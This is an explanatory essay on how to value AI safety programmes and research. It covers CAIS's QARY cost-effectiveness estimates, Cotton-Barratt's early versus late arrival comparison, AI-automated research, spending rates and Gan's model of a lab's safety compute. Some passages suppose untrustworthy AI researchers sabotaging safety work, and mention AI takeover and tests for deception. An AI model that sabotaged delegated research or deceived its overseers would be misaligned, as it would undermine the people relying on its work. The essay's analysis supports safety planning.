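E is scientist-equivalence, which compares a person's job with a scientist's. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. For a student who may never get any of these jobs, E is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it already includes the risk of not becoming a researcher. A is the person's research ability compared with the average in machine learning.

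The other five factors change over time. L is research labour, the share of a full working year that the person spends on research. R is the relevance of the topic, which CAIS sets at 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for work on trojans (harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model) and 0 for topics of little use to safety. P is productivity relative to the person's peak. D is the time discount, which reduces the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay. S is the probability that the person still works in AI. If someone moves from safety to another AI topic, they still count in S, and R falls instead.

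The benefit of a programme is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition, CAIS assumed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered already worked on trojans and that the rest worked on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It expected the competition to raise their later average to 5.15. Crediting the competition with all of their later research, instead of only the increase of 0.1, would overstate its lasting effect about fiftyfold.

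### The published estimates

The table gives CAIS's results per $1 million, before and after the adjustments for productivity, time and leaving AI.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1m before | QARYs per $1m after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school students | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
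| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

For comparison, CAIS estimated that paying a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year would yield 170 QARYs per $1 million, and that paying a PhD student for five years would yield 35 per $1 million. CAIS counted the scientist's year as 84 QARYs because it assumed the scientist had ten times the average ability and worked on a topic with ten times the standard relevance.

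The adjustments reduce Atlas's score by a factor of about 70, because its participants are still at school. The scores for the summer course and the stipends fall by a factor of about 50. The score for the student group, which includes some PhD students, falls by a factor of about 20, and the scores for the three programmes for working researchers fall by a factor of about 14. The ranking hardly changes, though the stipends drop to just below the Trojan Detection Challenge.

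QARYs exclude the work of politicians and lobbyists, as well as Atlas's aims beyond producing safety researchers. CAIS could not check its assumptions about Atlas with the main organisers, who were too busy, but it tried to be generous where it was unsure.

### A research year five years from now

A trainee who has a 90 percent chance of staying in AI each year has a 59 percent chance of remaining after five years (0.9^5). Over the same period, the time discount reduces the value of a research year to 33 percent (0.8^5). Together, the chance of leaving and the time discount reduce its expected value to about 19 percent (0.59 × 0.33). The 90 percent is illustrative, since CAIS used an S-shaped curve for the chance of staying.

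The effect is larger over a whole career. In CAIS's simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist who works on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. Without adjustment, they produce 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. With 90 percent retention and the 20 percent discount, this falls to 1.6 per $1 million.

Retention is clearly a survival probability, but the time discount is harder to interpret. CAIS justifies it mainly by diminishing returns. A new research field often grows exponentially, and one more person makes far more difference to a field of three than to a field of 300. CAIS thought that if researchers had begun mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) a year earlier, the field might have had 20 percent more people. On this reasoning, a researcher's work adds less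 in year five because the field has grown, even though nothing has failed.

A September 2025 count found about 600 people working in technical AI safety, a number growing by about 21 percent a year. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, that growth lowers it by about 17 percent a year. Diminishing returns can therefore account for most of CAIS's 20 percent annual discount, at least while the growth lasts. But CAIS applies the discount for 60 years. After 20 years, a research year retains about 1 percent of its original value, which fits this reasoning only if the field has become nearly 90 times larger.

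That leaves little room in the 20 percent for the chance that advanced AI arrives before the research is done. CAIS mentions early arrival only as a further reason the rate might be higher, and considers 30 percent plausible. Someone who expects a 10 percent yearly chance of arrival should therefore probably add it separately, which would lower the value of the research year in year five from 19 to 11 percent. Someone who starts from a 30 percent discount may already have included that chance, and adding it again would count it twice.

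Other people reject the discount because they think the best safety research needs more advanced models to study. If research becomes 20 percent more valuable with each year of delay, 0.23 research years done eight years from now are worth as much as one done today. Under CAIS's rate, it would take six research years done then to match one today. A third-year undergraduate needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD, so this disagreement can decide whether a funder should support students or established researchers.

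### How CAIS estimated conversions

The estimates also depend on how many participants switch to more relevant research. CAIS asked people who had run the programmes what they thought participants worked on before and afterwards, multiplied the answers by its own relevance scores, and adjusted them for consistency. It acknowledged that comparing participants' research records with those of a control group would be better. CAIS also said that the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance alone.

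Readers questioned the estimate for the NeurIPS social in particular. One read the published code and found that it modeled the event as raising attendees' average relevance by about a quarter, from about 0.21 to 0.26, which works out to about half a QARY per person. The reader was surprised that one social event would have so large an effect and asked where the number came from. The reader also noticed that one part of the code assumed 400 attendees while another produced an average of about 312.

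Another reader asked for the reasoning behind the conversions and still had little sense of why the organisers believed their numbers. CAIS replied that the assumed effects on relevance differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, whereas the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20, so the ranking depended mainly on costs. That is true of the model, but the reader objected that the real effects might differ by much more than a factor of two. If workshops convert 100 times as many people as socials do, workshops are much more cost-effective.

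Even if CAIS overestimated the social's effect by a factor of 170, the social would still be as cost-effective as the scientist. But one evening at a conference could not use $1 million. The social cost only $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 QARYs, which is equivalent to a rate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

### Why the highest estimates are probably too high

Each figure in the table reflects both a programme's true value and some error. The top programme usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error is positive. Anyone who picks it should therefore expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. The lowest estimates are likely to be too low for the same reason.

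A standard correction moves each estimate towards the average. The figures span several orders of magnitude, so it works on their logarithms:

corrected log = average log + w × (estimated log − average log),

where w is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between programmes. The average in CAIS's table, calculated this way, is about 290 QARYs per $1 million. If half of the variation is real, the social falls from 29,000 to about 2,900 and Atlas rises from 4.7 to about 37. The social is then about 80 times as cost-effective as Atlas instead of 6,200 times.

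The noisiest estimates need the most correction, which can change the ranking. If w is only 0.2 for the social, its figure drops to about 720, below the workshop's corrected 970. The social's estimate seems to be among the noisiest, because its budget is so small that the higher labour costs CAIS tested could use it all up and leave nothing for participants. An error in CAIS's general view of relevance would distort the ranking less, because it would move the estimates for many of the programmes together.

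Distant benefits deserve extra scepticism too. *Causes and uncertainty*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how uncertainty grows with time and shows why someone who updates on evidence may give less weight to longer-term forecasts. This scepticism is separate from the time discount, because a benefit 20 years away may be just as valuable as one today but is harder to forecast accurately.

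### The chance of no effect, and of harm

Multiplying a benefit by a survival probability can reduce it to zero but can't make it negative. CAIS's model has the same limit for graduates who go on to irrelevant work, which it counts as zero. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model for comparing charitable causes allows for projects that do harm. It runs 150,000 simulations and randomly decides in each whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. If a project would be worth 100 units if it succeeds and has a 30 percent chance of failing, a flat discount values it at 70 units. The simulations give 100 units in 70 percent of cases and zero in the rest, so the average is the same, but the user also sees how often the money is wasted.

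For a very large project on AI alignment, the default settings give a 97.3 percent chance of no effect. Any effect has a 70 percent chance of being good and a 30 percent chance of being bad, and a bad effect is 30 percent as large as a good one. If a good effect is worth 100 units, the expected value is 0.027 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30), or about 1.6 units. Ignoring the possible harm would raise this to about 1.9 units. The expected value would fall to zero if a bad effect were about 2.3 times as large as a good one.

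Some readers thought that a project costing at least $8 billion should have a better chance of achieving something. The modellers answered that alignment may be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough that researchers would solve it anyway, so extra money matters only if the difficulty is between those extremes. When a reader pointed out that the default settings made the large project more likely to fail than a small one, the modellers agreed that this looked wrong and said they would probably change it.

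The results for reducing extinction risk were too unstable to be much use for ranking. Where the model allowed for a long future, a few extreme outcomes dominated the average, which changed sign between runs of 150,000 simulations and stabilized only after billions. Rethink Priorities also warned that the model draws each input independently. If projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, the true expected value could be hugely negative.

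The most obvious harm from a training programme is that graduates may use their skills to make AI more powerful. In 2024 MATS, a research fellowship that pairs fellows with experienced safety researchers, surveyed people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, 78 percent worked on alignment and one person (1.4 percent) worked on AI capabilities. To cancel the benefit, that person would have to do 56 times as much harm as the average alignment worker did good. MATS later listed three alumni working on capabilities, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. But more than half of the alumni did not answer the survey, and those working on capabilities may have been less willing to reply. Safety research itself can also do harm if it speeds up AI development by making AI easier to sell.

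### From research years to lives

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator that also converts research into lives saved. With its default settings, it estimates that a new safety researcher's work does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to the health charities recommended by GiveWell, which compares charities' cost-effectiveness. The settings include a 0.75 percent risk of AI catastrophe, a 5 percent relative reduction in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles, and a 30 percent chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job.

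The calculator counts future people but discounts each generation by the risk of extinction from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war. This is the right discount because those causes are background risks, while AI catastrophe is the target risk. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2 percent risk per generation, the expected number of future births is about 3.3 / 0.02 = 165 billion. The calculator halves this to allow for an even chance that humanity would recover from an AI catastrophe. Adding the 8 billion people alive today gives about 90 billion. The 2 percent figure is deliberately pessimistic; experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk at about 3 percent per century, which would raise the total to nearly 230 billion.

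The calculator treats AI as a background risk for the health donations, which it values at 74 percent of their face value. Most of this discount comes from a 28.5 percent chance that AI goes well and soon ends the poverty and disease that the donations address, which would cancel their payoff. Hardly any of it comes from catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure, which the student admitted nobody has measured. One critic wanted the calculator to include the chance that safety research does harm. The student suggested a 10 percent chance that each doubling raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the value by a fifth. Others pointed out that a donor could match a researcher's work by funding safety research directly, for far less than $5 million a year. That comparison is more useful to anyone already convinced that AI safety matters.

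### What became of the trainees

More recent evidence suggests that most trainees stay in the field, at least at first. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety. MATS gives the same figure for its own alumni. But the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who leave the field may be less likely to mention a safety fellowship. If all the alumni missing from the sample had left, the share still in the field would be between 27 and 40 percent.

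Even if the 80 percent retention figure is accurate, it does not give a yearly hazard, because nobody has broken it down by years since the fellowship. If alumni finished one year ago on average, yearly retention is 80 percent, and 11 percent of trainees would remain after ten years at that rate. If they finished four years ago on average, yearly retention is about 95 percent, and 57 percent would remain.

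It is also hard to know what trainees would have done without the training. ARENA, a five-week technical course in London, reported that six of the 26 people who finished in June 2026 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the course did not get them those jobs, though it may have made them better at the work. Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. If so, the course saved the group about 120 weeks, or 2.4 working years. This may be too low, since one participant said the main benefit was having the structure to learn the material at all. In ARENA's sixth round, 23 participants were applying for safety jobs or planned to, but this is weak evidence of how many got one.

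When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their research skills and 30 with strengthening their résumés. Better skills are more valuable to the field because they add to the total amount of good research, while a better résumé may only win someone a job that an equally good applicant would have taken. MATS treats the survey, which 123 people chose to answer, as an upper bound on its impact.

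CAIS's estimate of 50 QARYs for a student group looks plausible compared with one recent case. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their student group found roles in AI safety that year. With 90 percent retention and the 20 percent discount, a scientist who starts today on a topic of standard relevance produces about three QARYs over a career, so fifteen would produce about 46. But the organisers call it an outlier year, some members would have found such roles anyway, and many of the roles may not be for scientists.

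Placement counts also miss people who leave early. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?* (2026) cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety and other causes they considered high-impact, in which 59 percent reported burnout and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample is small and self-selected, and many people who consider leaving a job stay in it. Still, better management or support might keep some people who would otherwise leave.

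The value of better retention depends largely on the time discount. Under CAIS's discount, raising yearly retention from 90 to 95 percent would increase each new researcher's QARYs by about 20 percent, equivalent to recruiting a fifth more people. Without the discount, the same increase in retention would roughly double each researcher's QARYs. A funder who expects safety research to remain valuable for decades should therefore spend much more on keeping researchers than one who shares CAIS's urgency.

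## Research for early or late arrival of advanced AI: Cotton-Barratt's comparison

A method for controlling advanced AI is useless if it is ready a year after someone has built such a system and lost control of it. Dangerous AI may also arrive before a student who needs eight years to qualify as a safety researcher has finished training. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so funders have to choose between work that would be ready for an early arrival and work that is useful only if there is more time.

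### When to do which kind of work

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that one main reason to wait is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that the real danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

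Other kinds of work are more valuable if they come early. Correcting a field's course sooner prevents more wasted effort if it is heading in the wrong direction. Training and better management also bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Recruitment can make a field grow exponentially, and Ord thought that an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this reason, since examples from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

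Ord therefore recommended a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, with most of the specific research to follow. This advice assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Technical AI safety has recently grown by 21 percent a year. At that rate, one hour of work becomes about one and a half hours after two years and a hundred hours after about 24 years.

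### Why a shorter deadline can make research more valuable

Cotton-Barratt replied in 2015 that specific research for an early arrival might still be the better investment, even though almost everyone then thought an early arrival unlikely. The argument starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the answer. A field that does 1,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline then has a 25 percent chance of success. With 10,000 the chance is 50 percent, and with 100,000 it is 75 percent. The chance rises with the logarithm of the total work, x:

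chance of success = a + c ln(x), so one more unit of work adds about c/x.

An extra 100 researcher-years raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point if the field would otherwise do 1,000, but by only 0.1 points if it would do 10,000. If advanced AI arrives early, the field has time for less work, so each extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by more. By this reasoning, a scenario that is a tenth as likely as another can deserve as much extra work if the field will do only a tenth as much work before it.

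The argument fails if the early scenario is hopeless. If the problem needs at least 5,000 researcher-years, or a chain of experiments that takes ten years, adding a little to a small effort achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the comparison depends heavily on assuming logarithmic returns, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusion.

### The direct model and the growth model

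Cotton-Barratt calls it "soon" (S) if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and "later" (L) if it arrives in the 50 years after that. The first model compares the direct value, v, of a little extra research aimed at each:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's research would be to it (which allows for nearsightedness), and r is the total relevant work people will do before the deadline.

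This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. The second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If a field has done h units so far, one more unit makes its total larger by a fraction 1/h at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, that fraction adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. The time available therefore drops out, and only past work matters:

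v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied the inputs.

| Input | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Past work, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

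With the medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so research for an early arrival is about three times as valuable as research for a late one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so research for a late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as research for an early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to lie between the two and tentatively concluded that the field was neglecting early scenarios.

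The estimates come from a handful of colleagues, which is weak evidence for the comparison. In the direct model, multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. In the growth model, the results range from 0.17 to 17. The extreme estimates may not all have come from the same person, but Cotton-Barratt notes that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

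Uncertainty about the total amount of work also matters, and the medians don't show it. If r is the ratio of the late total to the early one, the value of an extra unit depends on the average of 1/r, not on 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 2 or 18. Its average is 10, but the average of 1/r is about 0.28, the same as if r were 3.6. The direct model's answer then falls from 3.3 to about 1.2, because the world may keep neglecting the problem, which raises the expected value of extra work in late scenarios.

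### The comparison in late 2026

"Soon" meant before 2035, and many forecasters now expect advanced AI well before then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a group known for early forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In an earlier forecast, reported in a post on the blog Multiplier, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031.

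These forecasts can change quickly. In August, the AI Futures Project member with the earliest dates still gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much the finding should change their views.

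Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show much slower progress on real work than benchmarks suggest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear an AI takeover usually think the worst risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of arrival before 2035 and a 30 percent chance over the following 50 years. The probability ratio is 2 instead of 0.22. With the other inputs unchanged, the direct model gives 30 and the growth model gives 6, so both favour early scenarios. This gives funders limited help in choosing between projects, because almost any project they are considering today would count as work for "soon".

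Cotton-Barratt's method allows any boundary between early and late arrival, and a more useful comparison puts it at the end of 2028 and ends the late period in 2036. Moving these dates changes other inputs. If a typical early arrival comes at the end of 2027 and a typical late one five years later, 21 percent yearly growth makes the late total about 2.6 times the early one, far less than the old median of 10. Most current research is on current models and would count as past work for either scenario, so h(L)/h(S) is close to 1. The old figure of 1.5 for relevance still seems reasonable, since AI that arrives by 2028 will probably resemble today's. The probabilities in the table are illustrative. The middle row extends Greenblatt's forecast to 2036, and the last row loosely follows the AI Futures Project's forecast.

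| Forecast | Arrival by end of 2028 | Arrival 2029 to 2036 | Direct model, early/late | Growth model, early/late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 10% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 28% | 42% | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| Early | 75% | 20% | 15 | 3.8 |

Under the middle forecast, the two models disagree in almost the same way as in 2015, although every expected date has moved. They agree under the early forecast. A funder who accepts the early forecast has little reason to pay for research that will be ready only in the 2030s, but the sceptic has good reason to recruit.

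The table treats each project as useless in the other scenario. But a commenter on *broad timelines*, a 2026 essay by Ord, expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks this is less true of late work if AI comes early. Suppose early work is half as valuable as late work in the late scenario, and late work is a tenth as valuable as early work in the early one. In the growth model's middle row, early work is worth 0.67 units and late work 1 unit before this carry-over is counted. Including it gives 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17 units for early work and 1 + 0.067 = 1.07 for late work, which makes early work the more valuable of the two.

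A project that works in either scenario can still finish too late. If Greenblatt's probability rises steadily between the two dates, research due at the end of 2030 has about a 52 percent chance of being ready in time.

### What success is worth at different dates

Cotton-Barratt's formulas assign the same value to preventing an AI catastrophe no matter when the catastrophe would occur. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how well the future would go if humanity avoided an AI takeover, depending on when AI research became fully automated. They considered wars, pandemics, seizures of power by a small group and the values of whoever ends up in charge. One estimated that the future would be 29 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other estimated 54 percent.

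These other dangers are background risks, and they lower the value of preventing a takeover in 2027. Dividing the direct model's middle result of 2.6 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 2.0 or 1.7. The adjustment is modest and very uncertain. The researchers said they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

Forethought draws different conclusions for workers and funders. An experienced researcher who can start immediately should probably prepare for early arrival, because few such people exist and new ones take time to train. A funder with billions of dollars may do more good if AI arrives around 2035, since organisations can't usefully absorb that much money within a year or two. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is, so a funder still has to multiply the good done in each case by its probability.

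Multiplier combines the two considerations for someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in 2027 and 2028. Greenblatt placed 15 percent of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 45 percent between 2029 and 2036, and 40 percent later. These dates are later than Greenblatt's forecasts for AI because many decisions will come after AI arrives. If the degree makes a person 40 percent more effective until 2036, the person gives up 15 units of influence and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18, so the degree is worth taking.

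But Multiplier then gives work before 2029 three times the weight of work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third of the weight of work in that middle period. This raises the share before 2029 to 44 percent and lowers the share for 2029 to 2036 to 43 percent. The degree now gives up 44 units and gains only 17. The weights come from a survey on a slightly different question, and Multiplier says they may be totally wrong. They already account for how few people will work on an early arrival, so also multiplying them by r(L)/r(S) would count the same advantage twice.

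### Human research when AI can do research

The total r includes work by AI systems, which could soon outnumber human researchers. If humans would do 1,000 researcher-years before the deadline and AI adds 99,000, an extra 100 researcher-years of human work raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points instead of 1. On this view, human work done now loses 99 percent of its value, and a funder might do better to save the money and hire AI researchers later. Forethought expects AI labour to scale up easily, because an employer can run as many copies of a capable system as it can pay for.

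The calculation assumes that people can trust the AI researchers. Suppose instead that there is an even chance people can trust them, and that if not, people recognise the problem and use no AI labour. Human work then keeps its full value in the half of cases without AI labour, so the 100 years of work still add about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If the same work also raises the chance of trustworthy AI researchers by 2 points, it adds another point, because those researchers would raise the chance of success from 25 to 75 percent.

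It would be worse if people unknowingly relied on untrustworthy AI researchers. If that always ended in failure, ordinary human research would add almost nothing, because trustworthy AI would replace it and untrustworthy AI would cancel its benefits through sabotage or error. But raising the chance of trustworthy AI by 2 percentage points would raise the chance of success by 1.5 points. Later AI labour could therefore make a human project nearly worthless or unusually valuable, depending on whether the project helps people decide what to hand over, and to which systems.

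Evidence from November 2026 suggests that AI has not yet taken over the parts of safety research that need the most judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code for serving models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out that part of the overall rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

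Researchers who worked on safety monitoring for OpenAI's latest models credited people with every idea they named, while pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Documented human work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly because of a serious security incident in July. The company was adding people to this work while its agents improved.

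METR also found that models are still weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, where a computer can often check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is central to safety research, so this weakness limits how much models can contribute to it, though that may not last. One researcher at OpenAI had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for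 long.

If AI speeds up the building of powerful models more than it speeds up safety research, it also shortens the deadline. Halving the work that people can finish in time doubles the value of each extra unit under logarithmic returns. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how this could compound, with each generation of models arriving sooner and leaving less time to check it before it helps to build the next. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

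The strongest case for human research now is therefore for work on trust, such as tests for deception and ways to check research that no person has time to read. This work needs to be done before companies hand their research over to AI, which may happen well before any catastrophe. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A three-year grant that starts in January 2027 would end 21 months after that target. Routine experiments with clear answers can more safely wait until AI can do them cheaply.

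A deliberate pause could move the deadline back. Bostrom (2026) models when to launch superintelligence, based on the interests of existing people. Under many assumptions, he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers would spend the pause working on the systems they need to check, which would remove much of the nearsightedness. But funders can't count on a pause happening, and Bostrom warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.

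### How fast to spend the money

Funders were already modelling the choice between spending and saving before AI could do much research. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates the best yearly spending for a given forecast of AGI's arrival. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. Funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time. In most cases the best schedule did between 5 and 15 percent more good than spending only the interest.

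A commenter on the EA Forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a 2 percent discount rate was far too high for existential risks other than AI. At that yearly risk, humanity would have only a 13 percent chance of surviving a century. The commenter also found it odd that spending peaked after the most likely date for AGI. A later peak can make sense if the movement is growing quickly enough, because money spent later then achieves more if AGI has not yet arrived. In a different model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5 percent a year, even when AGI was likely to come early.

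Since then, the expected arrival dates for advanced AI have moved closer and the sums of money involved have grown enormously. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that spends 5 percent a year would still hold 90 percent of its money after two years, and one that spends 35 percent would hold 42 percent. If advanced AI arrives then and ends the chance to influence it, the unspent money will come too late to help, just as unfinished research would. The OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants across all causes were far below any of the recommended rates.

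The better argument for holding some money back is now that spending faster does little good if there are too few projects worth funding. A funder could later use the reserve to pay for AI systems that do research, once they are good enough, provided that companies will sell the systems' labour at the critical time and people have learned which systems to trust. A funder who keeps a reserve for this purpose should therefore pay now for the research that would make those systems trustworthy.

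## Safety compute at a frontier lab: Gan's models

Companies that build advanced AI have to divide computing power as well as money. A chip running a safety experiment can't serve a customer or train a stronger model at the same time. OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of its compute, but the size of such a pledge doesn't show how much danger the compute would remove.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tries to calculate this for a single lab. The lab uses 45 percent of its compute for customers, 5 percent for safety research and 50 percent for capability research, which makes its models stronger. Gan models the lab during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts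 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, defined as people irreversibly losing control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which offered them only as an example.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly danger of using a model of a given capability, so it adds up while the lab stays at that level. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

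Suppose a lab faces a state hazard of 1 percent a month, plus a total step hazard of 10 percent for reaching its next model. If it gets there in ten months, its cumulative hazard, H, is 10 × 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.20. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 18 percent. If the lab takes 20 months and learns nothing from the extra time, the accumulated state hazard doubles and the step hazard stays the same, so H rises to 0.30 and the probability to about 26 percent.

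Safety research can reverse this result. In Gan's model it builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers both hazards in the same proportion:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

F is the current level of capability, h the state hazard at that level, k the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v the number of units gained per month. Halving v halves the monthly step hazard but doubles the number of months needed to reach a given level, so the total step hazard is unchanged if S is constant. But S grows while the lab works on safety, so a slower lab knows more by the time it reaches each level. Slowing down reduces total hazard if this extra knowledge removes more hazard than the extra months of state hazard add.

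In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and delays the end of takeoff by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A complete 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause and the added compute then lets the lab move through the most dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on step hazard being no worse when capability jumps quickly, whereas many people who worry about pauses believe it is worse.

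### What halving the hazard achieves

If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, the probability of survival is 25 percent and the cumulative hazard is ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving the hazard to 0.693 lowers the probability of catastrophe to 50 percent. A 25 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.288, and halving that lowers the probability to about 13 percent.

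| Starting probability | Cumulative hazard | Probability after halving the hazard | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 13.4% | 11.6 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| 99% | 4.605 | 90.0% | 9.0 |

At low risks, halving the hazard nearly halves the probability of catastrophe. It lowers the probability much less when the risk is very high, because a world that avoids one disaster is soon hit by another. The probability falls by the most percentage points when it starts at 75 percent, Gan's main case. Someone who is almost certain of catastrophe should therefore value this kind of safety work less than someone who puts the probability at 75 percent.

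At the rate Gan uses, S grows by 0.0861 a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. One month of research therefore lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent, and a year lowers it by 64 percent, since e^(−12 × 0.0861) is about 0.36.

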